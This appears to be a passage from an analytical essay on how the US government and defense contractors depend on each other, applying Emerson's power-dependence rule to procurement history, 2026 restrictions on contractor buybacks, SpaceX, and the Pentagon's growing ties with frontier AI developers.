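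Both sides can cite the withdrawal from Afghanistan. President Biden ended the twenty-year war in August 2021 even though it had brought contractors a great deal of business, which suggests that they lacked the power to prolong it. Yet the Department of Defense's budget grew after the war ended, from $807 billion in fiscal 2021 to $850 billion in 2022 and $900 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 explains most of the first increase, since about $36 billion of it was supplemental money, largely for Ukraine. But the regular budget, which had included the cost of the Afghan war, also rose slightly in 2022 and then by about $50 billion in 2023. In December 2021, before the invasion, Congress had voted to authorize about $25 billion more than Biden had requested. Many members said they were worried about China, whose forces had been growing for two decades,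 but many also came from districts that build ships and aircraft. Some of the extra money was for 12 Navy fighters that the Pentagon had not asked for.

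## What the state can do to its contractors, and where its power stops

The government can cancel a contractor's biggest program, audit its accounts, block its mergers and, under a January 2026 order, try to stop it from paying dividends. But Congress also sometimes buys fighters and tanks that the military has not requested, which makes the contractors look like the stronger party. We can't tell which side depends on the other by listing punishments and favors, so we need a way to measure dependence.

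### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a rule for this in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Under Emerson's rule, B depends more on A the more B wants something A controls, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. The fallbacks in the bargaining formula express the same idea for prices, but Emerson's rule also covers other things the parties may want from each other, such as a new factory or political loyalty.

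When two parties depend heavily on each other, each has a lot of power over the other, neither has much of an advantage, and a break would hurt both. So evidence that contractors need the Pentagon does not show that the Pentagon can do without them.

Three signs of dependence are fairly easy to observe: how much of one party's business comes from the other, how many alternatives it has, and how long it would take to switch. According to Lockheed Martin's annual report for 2024, the US government accounted for 73% of its $71 billion in sales, foreign customers for 26%, and American commercial customers for 1%.

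| Sign | Lockheed Martin's dependence on the government | The government's dependence on Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of business | 73% of sales | About 5% of the defense budget |
| Alternatives | Mostly foreign governments, and exports need Washington's permission | No other American stealth fighter in production and no other submarine-launched nuclear missile, but rivals for much else |
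| Time to switch | Many years, since it has almost no civilian business to expand | About 14 years from the F-35 contract to the first combat-ready squadron |

Lockheed Martin is much weaker than the government by share of business, but the balance is closer to even on the other two signs. The 5% also understates what the government would lose, because it measures the cost of the weapons rather than how much the military depends on them. For example, the Black Hawk's control knob was worth $15 but could ground the helicopter.

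In 1979 the organizational researcher Gerald Salancik tested this kind of reasoning by asking large defense contractors about their efforts to hire women, which federal rules required. Companies that relied more on government sales tended to give fuller answers, but the link was weaker when the government also relied on the company. Emerson's rule would predict this pattern, though answering a letter is a much smaller concession than giving up a dividend.

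### A head office, a public body or a captured state

Seymour Melman thought the government was clearly in charge of its contractors. In *Pentagon Capitalism*, he compared it to the head office of a corporation with many divisions. A head office decides what each division will make, provides capital, sets the accounting rules and approves large outlays, but leaves daily operations to local managers. McNamara's Pentagon did much the same. It specified the weapons, advanced money as work progressed, stationed inspectors in the factories and, in 1965, put most contract auditing under a single agency. Melman concluded that the heads of these companies were in effect branch managers. He did not think this made the system any more restrained, because the people who run a head office also want it to grow.

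The comparison between the Pentagon and a corporate head office fails when a contractor performs badly. A head office can fire a division's manager or give the work to another division. The Pentagon could do neither in 1970, when Lockheed could not deliver the C-5A at the agreed price, and the Pentagon paid most of the extra cost. McNamara had also weakened the government's bargaining position on rifles by closing the Springfield Armory in 1968. The armory had designed and made Army rifles for well over a century and had given the Army some idea of what a rifle should cost.

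In a 1969 article for The New York Times Magazine, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the big defense firms were really public firms. They sold mainly to the government, often worked in plants it owned and used its money as working capital, and it usually covered their cost overruns. He thought that calling them private mostly protected them from the scrutiny public agencies face and left them free to lobby. He proposed that the Treasury nationalize the most specialized companies and give their shareholders government bonds in exchange.

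In *Economics and the Public Purpose* (1973), Galbraith described a "bureaucratic symbiosis" in which a company and the agency that buys from it help each other grow. He did not think that dependence on public money made the firms obedient, which puts his view closer to the iron triangle than to Melman's picture of the Pentagon as the firms' head office.

The idea that defense contractors are part of the state has returned, this time from a Republican administration. In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called Lockheed Martin "basically an arm" of the government and said that it got 97% of its revenue from the government, well above the company's own figure. But Lockheed Martin has private shareholders, and a president would not need to order a division of the government to stop paying dividends. Contractors' shareholders also sometimes bear real losses, as Boeing's did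 on the KC-46 tanker.

The opposite view is that the contractors have captured the state. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation that affects them and have it run for their benefit, because they care about it far more than the public does. Applied to defense, the argument is that contractors help write the requirements, employ the officials who used to enforce the rules, and have allies in Congress who will restore whatever the Pentagon cuts.

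These views lead to different predictions about punishment. If Melman was right, harsh measures should work whenever senior officials want them to. If contractors have captured the state, we should expect officials to rarely try them. Emerson's rule implies that the result depends mostly on the supplier, and that even a determined president will have trouble punishing a company he cannot replace.

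### Canceling, auditing, blocking and commandeering

The government's most drastic power over a program is to cancel it. Nearly all its contracts let it stop the work at any time, without proving that the contractor did anything wrong. It must then pay for the work already done, plus a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit the contractor expected from the rest.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld used this power in 2002 to cancel the Crusader, an $11 billion program to build the Army a mobile howitzer, because he thought it too heavy for the wars he expected to fight. The contractor, United Defense, was controlled by the Carlyle Group, an investment firm whose chairman, Frank Carlucci, was a former defense secretary and an old friend of Rumsfeld's. The Army also wanted the gun, and some of its officials lobbied Congress against Rumsfeld. The cancellation counts against both Mills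 and the capture theory. But Rumsfeld could cancel the program, as Emerson's rule explains, because the Army already had howitzers and could wait for a better one. United Defense soon received work on a lighter cannon, which reduced its loss.

Audits and profit rules let the government recover money after it has signed a contract. In October 2024 Raytheon agreed to pay more than $950 million to settle several cases, one of which concerned bribes to an official in Qatar. About $428 million of that was for misleading the Pentagon about its costs on weapons contracts, including some for the Patriot air defense system. An independent monitor was to watch the company for three years. The law allows the government to bar companies from new contracts in serious cases, but it did not bar Raytheon. Doing so would have been hard while the United States and Ukraine were both short of Patriot missiles.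 In 2026 the Pentagon did exclude a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, but over a disagreement about how the military could use its product.

The government can also stop contractors from buying one another. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission sued to block Lockheed Martin's $4.4 billion purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne, which supplied rocket motors to both Lockheed Martin and its rivals. Owning Aerojet would have allowed Lockheed Martin to charge those rivals more or make them wait. Lockheed Martin gave up the deal within weeks. But blocking a merger cannot bring back suppliers that have already disappeared, and by 2022 Aerojet and Northrop Grumman were the only two large American makers of these motors.

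The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further. It lets the government give a contract a priority rating, which compels the company to accept the order and fill it before its other work. In June 2007 the Pentagon gave its highest rating to armored trucks that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq. Makers of steel and tires had to supply the truck builders first, and monthly output rose from fewer than 100 trucks to more than 1,000 by the end of the year. The rating probably explains only part of the increase, since the Pentagon was also spending billions of dollars and buying from several manufacturers at once. A rating only puts military orders ahead of others, so it helps little when a single factory already works only for the military and cannot produce any faster.

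The law also limits what the state can do. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so.

### The government as shareholder

The Trump administration has also begun buying stakes in companies, which earlier administrations rarely did outside wars and financial crises. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California and makes them into magnets. The deal made the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder, with a potential stake of about 15%, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's missile propulsion business, which consists largely of Aerojet Rocketdyne. L3Harris bought Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2023, after Lockheed Martin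 gave up trying to buy it.

A government stake in a supplier can create capacity that private investors would not pay for, and so reduce the government's dependence on foreign suppliers or on a single domestic one. It does not necessarily give the government more control. If the Pentagon owns 15% of a supplier and overpays it by $100, it gets back at most $15 as a shareholder, so it still has nearly as much reason to bargain hard. The bigger difficulty comes when the Pentagon chooses between suppliers. Northrop Grumman also makes rocket motors, and may reasonably wonder whether officials who have put $1 billion into its competitor will judge the two companies' bids fairly.

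As a shareholder, the government also stands to gain from dividends, which it is trying to restrict elsewhere. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Senate's defense bill would limit such investments, create a board to oversee them and require briefings.

### The order on buybacks and dividends

A company can invest its profits, keep them as cash, or pay them out to shareholders through dividends or buybacks. In a buyback, it purchases its own shares and so raises the value of those that remain. A Pentagon study published in 2023 found that large contractors had paid out far more to shareholders in the 2010s than in the previous decade, while investing a smaller share of their revenue in research and equipment. By 2026 the Pentagon badly wanted more missiles, and the companies that made them were still buying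 back shares.

President Trump's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), an executive order signed on January 7, tries to change this. Its opening section says that underperforming contractors may not pay dividends or buy back stock, "effective immediately", but the provisions for enforcing this take longer to apply. The secretary of war must first identify contractors that are underperforming while paying out money to shareholders. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026) describes the review, notice and negotiation that follow. According to another law firm, Pillsbury, the secretary also had 60 days to start putting similar restrictions and limits on executives' pay into new and renewed contracts.

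The secretary has broad discretion over whom to name. Reed Smith, a third firm, pointed out that the order left open how he would measure underperformance and enforce the ban. This vagueness may have made the order more effective at first, because a company that does not know how it will be judged has reason to be especially cautious, and its board can postpone a buyback with little harm.

In August 2026 Senators Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Elizabeth Warren reported that the order was working. Their staff reviewed the earnings calls of four primes (General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX) and found that payouts to shareholders in the first quarter of 2026 were 36% lower than a year earlier. Phillips (2026), in *Progressive praise for Trump as Warren backs push to curb defense contractor*, puts the fall at $2 billion. The companies still expected strong results, and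 many had raised their capital spending, according to KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*. Including Boeing, the fifth big prime, would have added little to the comparison because it had stopped paying common dividends and buying back shares years before.

The fall came right after the order, as one would expect if it had worked, but a single quarter is weak evidence. Most of the 36% fall probably came from buybacks, which are much less steady than dividends. A company that buys back $2 billion of shares every year might buy $1 billion in the first quarter of one year and $200 million in the first quarter of the next. Its first-quarter buybacks would then fall by 80%, even though its annual plans had not changed.

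The companies also had new uses for their cash. On January 6, the day before the order, Lockheed Martin announced an agreement with the Pentagon to raise its output of PAC-3 interceptors, the missiles that Patriot batteries fire, from about 600 a year to 2,000. The war with Iran began on February 28 and used up large numbers of missiles. A company about to expand a factory would probably buy back fewer shares whatever the president had ordered. Defense share prices had also risen early in the year, partly because Trump had called for a $1.5 trillion budget, and some boards may have thought the shares too expensive to buy back.

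Lee and Warren want Congress to put the order into law, so they had a reason to credit it with the fall in payouts. A better test would follow payouts for several quarters and compare the four primes with aerospace companies that sell little to the Pentagon. If the order caused the fall, payouts should have dropped further at the primes, especially those with late programs, than at the other companies. Even then, the order's effect would be hard to separate from that of the missile agreements, because the same officials were pressing the same companies over both.

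A ban on share buybacks leaves a company with cash but no reason to spend it on a factory, because a missile plant is useless if the Pentagon later cuts its order. An agreement to buy missiles for several years reduces that risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that companies buy back shares only with money left over after meeting their investment commitments. That may be true, but a company will commit to less investment if it expects few orders.

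### The clause in the defense bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a restriction to its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that is much broader than the order, which applies only to contractors that underperform. According to Mayer Brown's *Senate NDAA Would Impose Sweeping New Restrictions on Stock Buybacks and Dividends* (2026), Section 815 of the bill would require every company that signs a Pentagon contract on or after June 15, 2027 to agree in writing to make no buybacks and pay no dividends, regardless of the contract's size or the company's record.

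The secretary could waive the ban for a company with an approved plan to invest in areas such as production capacity, machine tools or training. Costs that the government already reimburses would not count toward that investment. A company that failed to carry out its plan could lose its waiver or its progress payments, the money it receives while work is under way. The clause would expire at the start of 2031.

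More than 40 trade associations asked the Senate to remove the restriction on contractors' payouts. Neil Bradley of the Chamber of Commerce told *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026) that companies with a small defense business would give it up rather than let the government control their payouts. Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had proposed a narrower restriction in the House, replied that contractors were spending public money on buybacks when they should be investing it.

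Emerson's rule suggests that Bradley is right about some companies and wrong about others. Lockheed Martin cannot give up 73% of its sales, so it would have to produce an investment plan and ask for a waiver. A software company that earns 1% of its revenue from the Pentagon could leave. The clause would therefore most affect companies that already depend on the government, and might drive away newcomers that could make the government less dependent on those companies. A minimum contract size would remove much of this problem, and Mayer Brown thought in July that negotiators might well narrow the clause in this or a similar way.

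Congress had not settled the matter by the middle of November. The House bill has no matching clause because Deluzio's amendment failed, so the decision fell to the negotiators who reconcile the two bills. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, urged them on September 3 to keep Section 815. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged them to drop it a month later in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Former senator Pat Toomey (2026) also argued against it on November 16 in *The defense bill provision that would leave our warfighters less safe*.

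Lee and Warren blamed the "military industrial complex" for the campaign against their clause, but the bill as a whole was late mainly for other reasons. Chantelle Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats blocked the Senate version because they objected to the war with Iran. House Republicans tied their version to an unrelated bill on voter identification.

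### Knowledge the government gave up

Each of these powers requires officials who can tell whether a contractor is performing badly, and the Pentagon has fewer of them than it once did. Its inspector general reported in 2000 that the department had cut its acquisition workforce from about 460,000 people to 230,000 in nine years. Over the same period, the value of its purchases fell by only about 3%, and the number of purchases rose.

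The Coast Guard's Deepwater program shows what can happen when a buyer lacks its own experts. In 2002 the Coast Guard, which is outside the Defense Department but buys from many of the same companies, hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to plan and manage the replacement of much of its fleet. The joint venture helped decide what the Coast Guard needed, supplied much of it, and had a large say in whether the results were good enough. An early project lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 feet to 123. The hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard took all eight out of service in 2006, after spending nearly $100 million on them. In 2007 it took back management of the program.

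Deepwater supports the idea that contractors can gain control without corrupting anyone, because nobody in the government knows enough to object. It also shows that a government can recover some control if it hires engineers, though that takes years.

The government often knows even less about the companies further down the supply chain. *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* (Renshaw, 2026) describes another order Trump signed in July 2026. The order makes it harder for contractors to get permission to buy materials from China and other prohibited sources, and directs the Pentagon to write rules that would make them trace designated weapons back to the raw materials. Contractors that do not try hard enough to find other suppliers could lose their contracts. This threat is strong but hard to enforce, because the Pentagon will have to rely largely on the contractors'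 own accounts of where their parts come from, and it cannot cancel many missile contracts over Chinese minerals while it is trying to buy more missiles.

### When the supplier has no substitute

Trump had already run into this problem with Raytheon. On the day he signed the buyback order, he singled the company out on social media as the least responsive of the defense contractors, and threatened to end its business with the Pentagon unless it invested more. He could hardly have carried out the threat, because Raytheon is the only maker of the Tomahawk cruise missile and of the AMRAAM, the main American medium-range air-to-air missile. Less than a month later, the Pentagon signed agreements of up to seven years with the company to increase production of both missiles and several others. Trump may have got the investment he wanted, and the threat may have helped, but the company also got the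 promise of much larger orders.

Trump's quarrel with Elon Musk in June 2025 was a clearer test, because the president openly wanted to punish the supplier. Musk had left the administration a few days earlier and was attacking its main tax and spending bill. On June 5 Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions of dollars would be to end government subsidies and contracts for Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately.

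Dragon was the only American vehicle then carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had tried to avoid depending on one company by awarding contracts for crew capsules to both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014, and Boeing's was the larger. But Boeing's Starliner had so much trouble on its first flight with astronauts, in 2024, that NASA brought it back empty, and its two astronauts came home on a Dragon the following March. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to buy seats from Russia.

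The military had more choice, though not much. In April 2025 the Space Force had divided its most demanding launches for the next several years among three companies. It expected to give 28 missions to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance (ULA, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin) and seven to Blue Origin. ULA's new Vulcan rocket had only just won approval for military launches and had not yet flown one. Blue Origin's New Glenn had flown once and was not yet approved.

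SpaceX depended less on the government than a traditional prime contractor does. Two days before the quarrel, Musk had said the company would take in about $15.5 billion that year, with about $1.1 billion, or 7%, coming from NASA. That share leaves out the Pentagon, and Musk had every reason to make the company look independent. Most of the remaining revenue came from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The government could have hurt the company in other ways, because SpaceX needs federal licenses to launch and uses federal land at Cape Canaveral and in California. But grounding SpaceX's rockets would also have grounded the government satellites and astronauts that fly on them.

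Both men backed down, and Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration reviewed SpaceX's contracts soon after the quarrel and concluded that it could not cancel most of them because they were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. If the report is right, it is unusually direct evidence for Emerson's rule, since officials looked for a way to cancel the contracts and found that the government depended too heavily on most of them. It is less certain that Trump would otherwise have cancelled them. He may have been venting, and the two were on better terms again by the end of the year.

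The government had helped create this dependence by trying to escape an earlier one on ULA, which had nearly all the military's large launches in the 2000s. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion cargo contract in December 2008. It sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete for military launches and won approval for them the next year. Its rockets were cheaper and flew far more often, so SpaceX became the supplier the government could not replace.

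In October 2025, four months after the quarrel, the Space Force assigned seven future missions. SpaceX received five, worth $714 million, and ULA received two. Vulcan and New Glenn may eventually give the military a real choice, but a president who wants to punish a supplier today can rely only on rockets that are already flying.

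## How national-security framing ties AI developers to the state

SpaceX needed government contracts to survive its early years. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, grew instead on private investment and civilian sales, and most did little work for the Pentagon before 2024. They are tied to the state less by military orders than by the argument that advanced AI will decide the contest between the United States and China, and that the government must therefore help the American companies that build it and not hinder them.

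### What people ask for in the name of the race

The argument has four steps. The country that leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage. China is close behind the United States. A few private American companies will determine whether China catches up. Those companies will go faster if the government gives them what they want. A person can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth, because some of what the companies want may not help the United States stay ahead.

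President Trump took up the argument at the start of his second term. On January 21, 2025, he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, and promised emergency declarations to speed up construction. Six days later he called a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Developers and officials have since made many requests and decisions on the same grounds:

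| Date | Who | Request or decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Relief from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027; tighter export controls on chips |
| July 2025 | Trump, with his AI Action Plan | Faster permits for data centers; federal help with AI exports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity every year |
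| December 2025 | Trump, by executive order | Lawsuits by the Justice Department against state AI laws |

Energy matters so much to AI developers because they build on such a large scale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company with such plans needs power stations, grid connections and building permits far more than it needs a military customer.

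OpenAI supported its October request by citing an "electron gap", noting that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. Anyone can check these figures, unlike those behind the missile gap of the 1950s. But they cover electricity for all uses, including steel mills and electric cars, and most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants. The gap is therefore real but weak evidence of which country has more power to spare for AI.

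The same national-security argument can support opposite requests, so an official who accepts it still has to decide whether to restrict chip sales to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, wants to sell more of them there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a ban pushes Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips and loosens American technology's hold on the market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants tighter controls, and in January 2026 he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The month before, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Each executive's position would help his own company, because Nvidia would sell more chips under looser controls and Anthropic's Chinese competitors would get fewer under tighter ones.

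Congress has not always accepted the argument. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and supporters of the ban said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. The Senate removed the clause 99 to 1. Later that year, an attempt to add a similar clause to the annual defense bill failed, and Trump issued his December order instead.

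Defenders of a company can also use the national-security argument against the government. After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Minevich (2026) warned in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* that the decision might weaken America's most advanced AI company just when the country needed it most. If that is right, a leading developer is too important to punish, much as Lockheed was in 1970. But a company that persuades officials its product will decide wars also gives them a reason to control it. During a standoff between Anthropic and the administration in June 2026, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected government intervention because AI companies were building something powerful enough to scare people.

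### The June 2026 orders

Trump turned the argument into instructions to federal agencies in two documents that June. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, he had planned to sign the first on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns. BGR described the order he signed on June 2 as a scaled-back version, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft nearly identical to the signed order. Both say the signed order relies on voluntary cooperation.

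The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws. It expressly creates no license or permit for new models, so the government gets early access only if the developer agrees.

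The second document, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (June 5, 2026), is stricter because it concerns what the government itself buys. In this memorandum, Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. The agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies.

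Agency heads can waive that last rule for up to a year at a time when national security requires it. The waiver's drafters evidently expected that an agency might still need a company it was supposed to drop.

In return, developers can choose to receive threat intelligence, help vetting staff, joint security exercises and technical support similar to what the government gives arms makers. Trump's aides presented the memorandum as a solution to dependence, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames the Biden administration's earlier memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Buying from several vendors is a sensible remedy, which the Navy applied to its DD-21 warship in 1998, but it does not reduce dependence on the industry as a whole.

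The administration was even gentler with the companies' civilian business. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, with commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe as voluntary (*AISN #83*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as the companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

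### From Project Maven to the classified networks

The military's ties to these companies began in 2017, when the Pentagon launched Project Maven to find targets and other intelligence with commercial AI, starting with objects in drone video. Google was the project's main industrial partner, and thousands of its employees protested. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it soon published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

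Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. Its Maven Smart System now combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and uses AI tools to turn it into recommended targets. The military has used the system for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that taxpayers paid to develop the system, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with Palantir to almost $1.3 billion.

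Google's departure barely delayed the Pentagon, because Palantir wanted the work, but it may have left the Pentagon with less control. Google's business did not depend on the military, whereas Palantir earned 55% of its revenue from governments in 2024 and so had a strong incentive to make itself hard to replace.

One by one, the other developers became more open to military work. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Anthropic began offering its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025. Two of its executives explained the change partly by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they said democracies should win. In July the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By then the Army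 had also commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as Reserve officers.

The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for sharing data in both directions. Unlike vendors that simply license software to a customer, these companies learn what the military wants to do with AI and help decide how it will do it, much as aircraft makers helped the Air Force write its requirements.

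OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a type of deal that Congress exempted from most procurement rules, including those that make contractors certify their costs. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the company completes it successfully, the law allows officials to award the production contract without another competition. A prototype deal worth little to the company can therefore lead to a much larger order.

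In one of the released papers, an updated version of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, 2026, in which OpenAI appeared to accept that version. OpenAI replied that the released text was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the signed contract, then retracted this within hours. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

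The papers prove that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. If OpenAI's account is right, the company removed a term the Pentagon wanted and still kept the contract, which suggests that it had a fairly strong bargaining position.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks.

### Where AI developers resemble arms makers

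Competition among sellers is at least as strong for AI models as for major weapons. Four developers won the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, while three companies make American military aircraft and two build American surface warships. Newcomers have also succeeded more recently in AI. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had a Pentagon agreement two years later. But the cost of competing now discourages others. Anthropic's operating expenses alone reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The government also needs some of these developers or their owners for other services. Google sells cloud computing, and SpaceX now owns xAI.

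Lock-in depends on whether the military is replacing a model or the platform around it. In a hypothetical case, an agency has built 300 tasks around one company's model. Adapting and testing a rival's model would cost $40,000 a task, or $12 million, while testing the present supplier's next model would cost $30,000 a task, or $9 million. Switching would therefore cost only $3 million more than staying, and if the rival saved the agency $6 million a year, it would recover the difference in six months. If the agency could stay without testing a new model, it would need two years to recover the full $12 million, and both models would probably be obsolete by then. Rapid progress weakens lock-in because the agency can switch when it would have to test a new model anyway, whereas the Air Force does not get a chance to replace the F-35 every time Lockheed Martin updates it.

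A platform such as the Maven Smart System is much harder to leave, because it holds the data and thousands of users are used to working with it. Toh and Mullins regard data as the main new source of dependence. They also cite a Navy cloud system that could not move off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt. The software that connects the models to military data is therefore the closest parallel to the F-35's missing drawings, and its owners have the most to gain from a rule that lets them keep such knowledge private.

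AI companies and their investors have entered politics faster than arms makers did. Defense companies contributed about $285 million to campaigns over two decades. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year, and it promised to oppose policies that would help China take the lead in AI.

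The comparison exaggerates the difference, since contractors spend most of their political money on lobbying. The new money is also meant to shape the rules for AI and has little to do with military orders, so George Stigler's theory of regulation describes it better than the iron triangle does. The developers also disagree about what they want. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that favors stronger safeguards, whereas the contractors' trade associations jointly opposed the right to repair. AI developers also lack the arms makers' best asset in Congress, jobs in members' districts, because a finished data center employs few people. Many towns also resent the electricity it uses.

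The resemblance is closest in threat assessment. AI developers can see who misuses or copies their models, whereas Convair's Thomas Lanphier had no special means of checking his figures for Soviet missiles. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another's answers. Four months later, Trump's memorandum directed agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks". Anthropic and OpenAI, which had complained about DeepSeek, may have put the subject on the government's agenda, though intelligence agencies may also have raised it on their own.

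AI developers gain when officials take warnings about Chinese AI seriously, because the usual response is to restrict the developers' Chinese competitors. The warnings aren't false just because developers benefit from them, and outsiders can test part of the claim that China is close behind, since Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. But outsiders can't test unreleased models or forecasts of how much a lead of a few months would matter in a war.

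### How much of Anthropic's revenue is military

AI developers differ most clearly from arms makers in their finances. In March 2026, Anthropic's executives told a court what the company stood to lose if the government stopped buying from it. The head of its public-sector business put existing and expected Defense Department contracts at more than $150 million a year, according to Reuters' summary of the filings, carried in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. By comparison, the company's total revenue was $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion for the third, according to Nolan's figures from the filing for its planned share sale. Revenue grew by about 144% between the first quarter and the second, so first-quarter revenue must have been about $4.8 billion.

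Contracts worth $150 million a year bring in $37.5 million a quarter. The share is then

defense share = 37.5 million / quarterly revenue

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Share from the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 0.2% |

The figures for the second and third quarters are hypothetical, because the government had by then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. They show how little the contracts would have mattered if the relationship had continued unchanged. The contracts might have grown. Anthropic's chief financial officer told the same court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone. But even $900 million would have been less than 3% of the roughly $33 billion the company took in over the first nine months of the year. Sacra,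 an investment research company, notes that no single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in that period.

Lockheed Martin, by contrast, gets 73% of its sales from the US government. Anthropic hardly needs the Pentagon as a customer by Emerson's measure of dependence, but it depends on the government in other ways. Its chief financial officer estimated that the dispute could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, because contractors and cautious civilian customers might also leave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the share prospectus gives investors a similar warning and lists possible nationalization among the company's political risks. John Kenneth Galbraith wanted to nationalize arms makers because they lived on public money, whereas a government would take over an AI developer because of what its models could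 do, even if the state had paid little for them.

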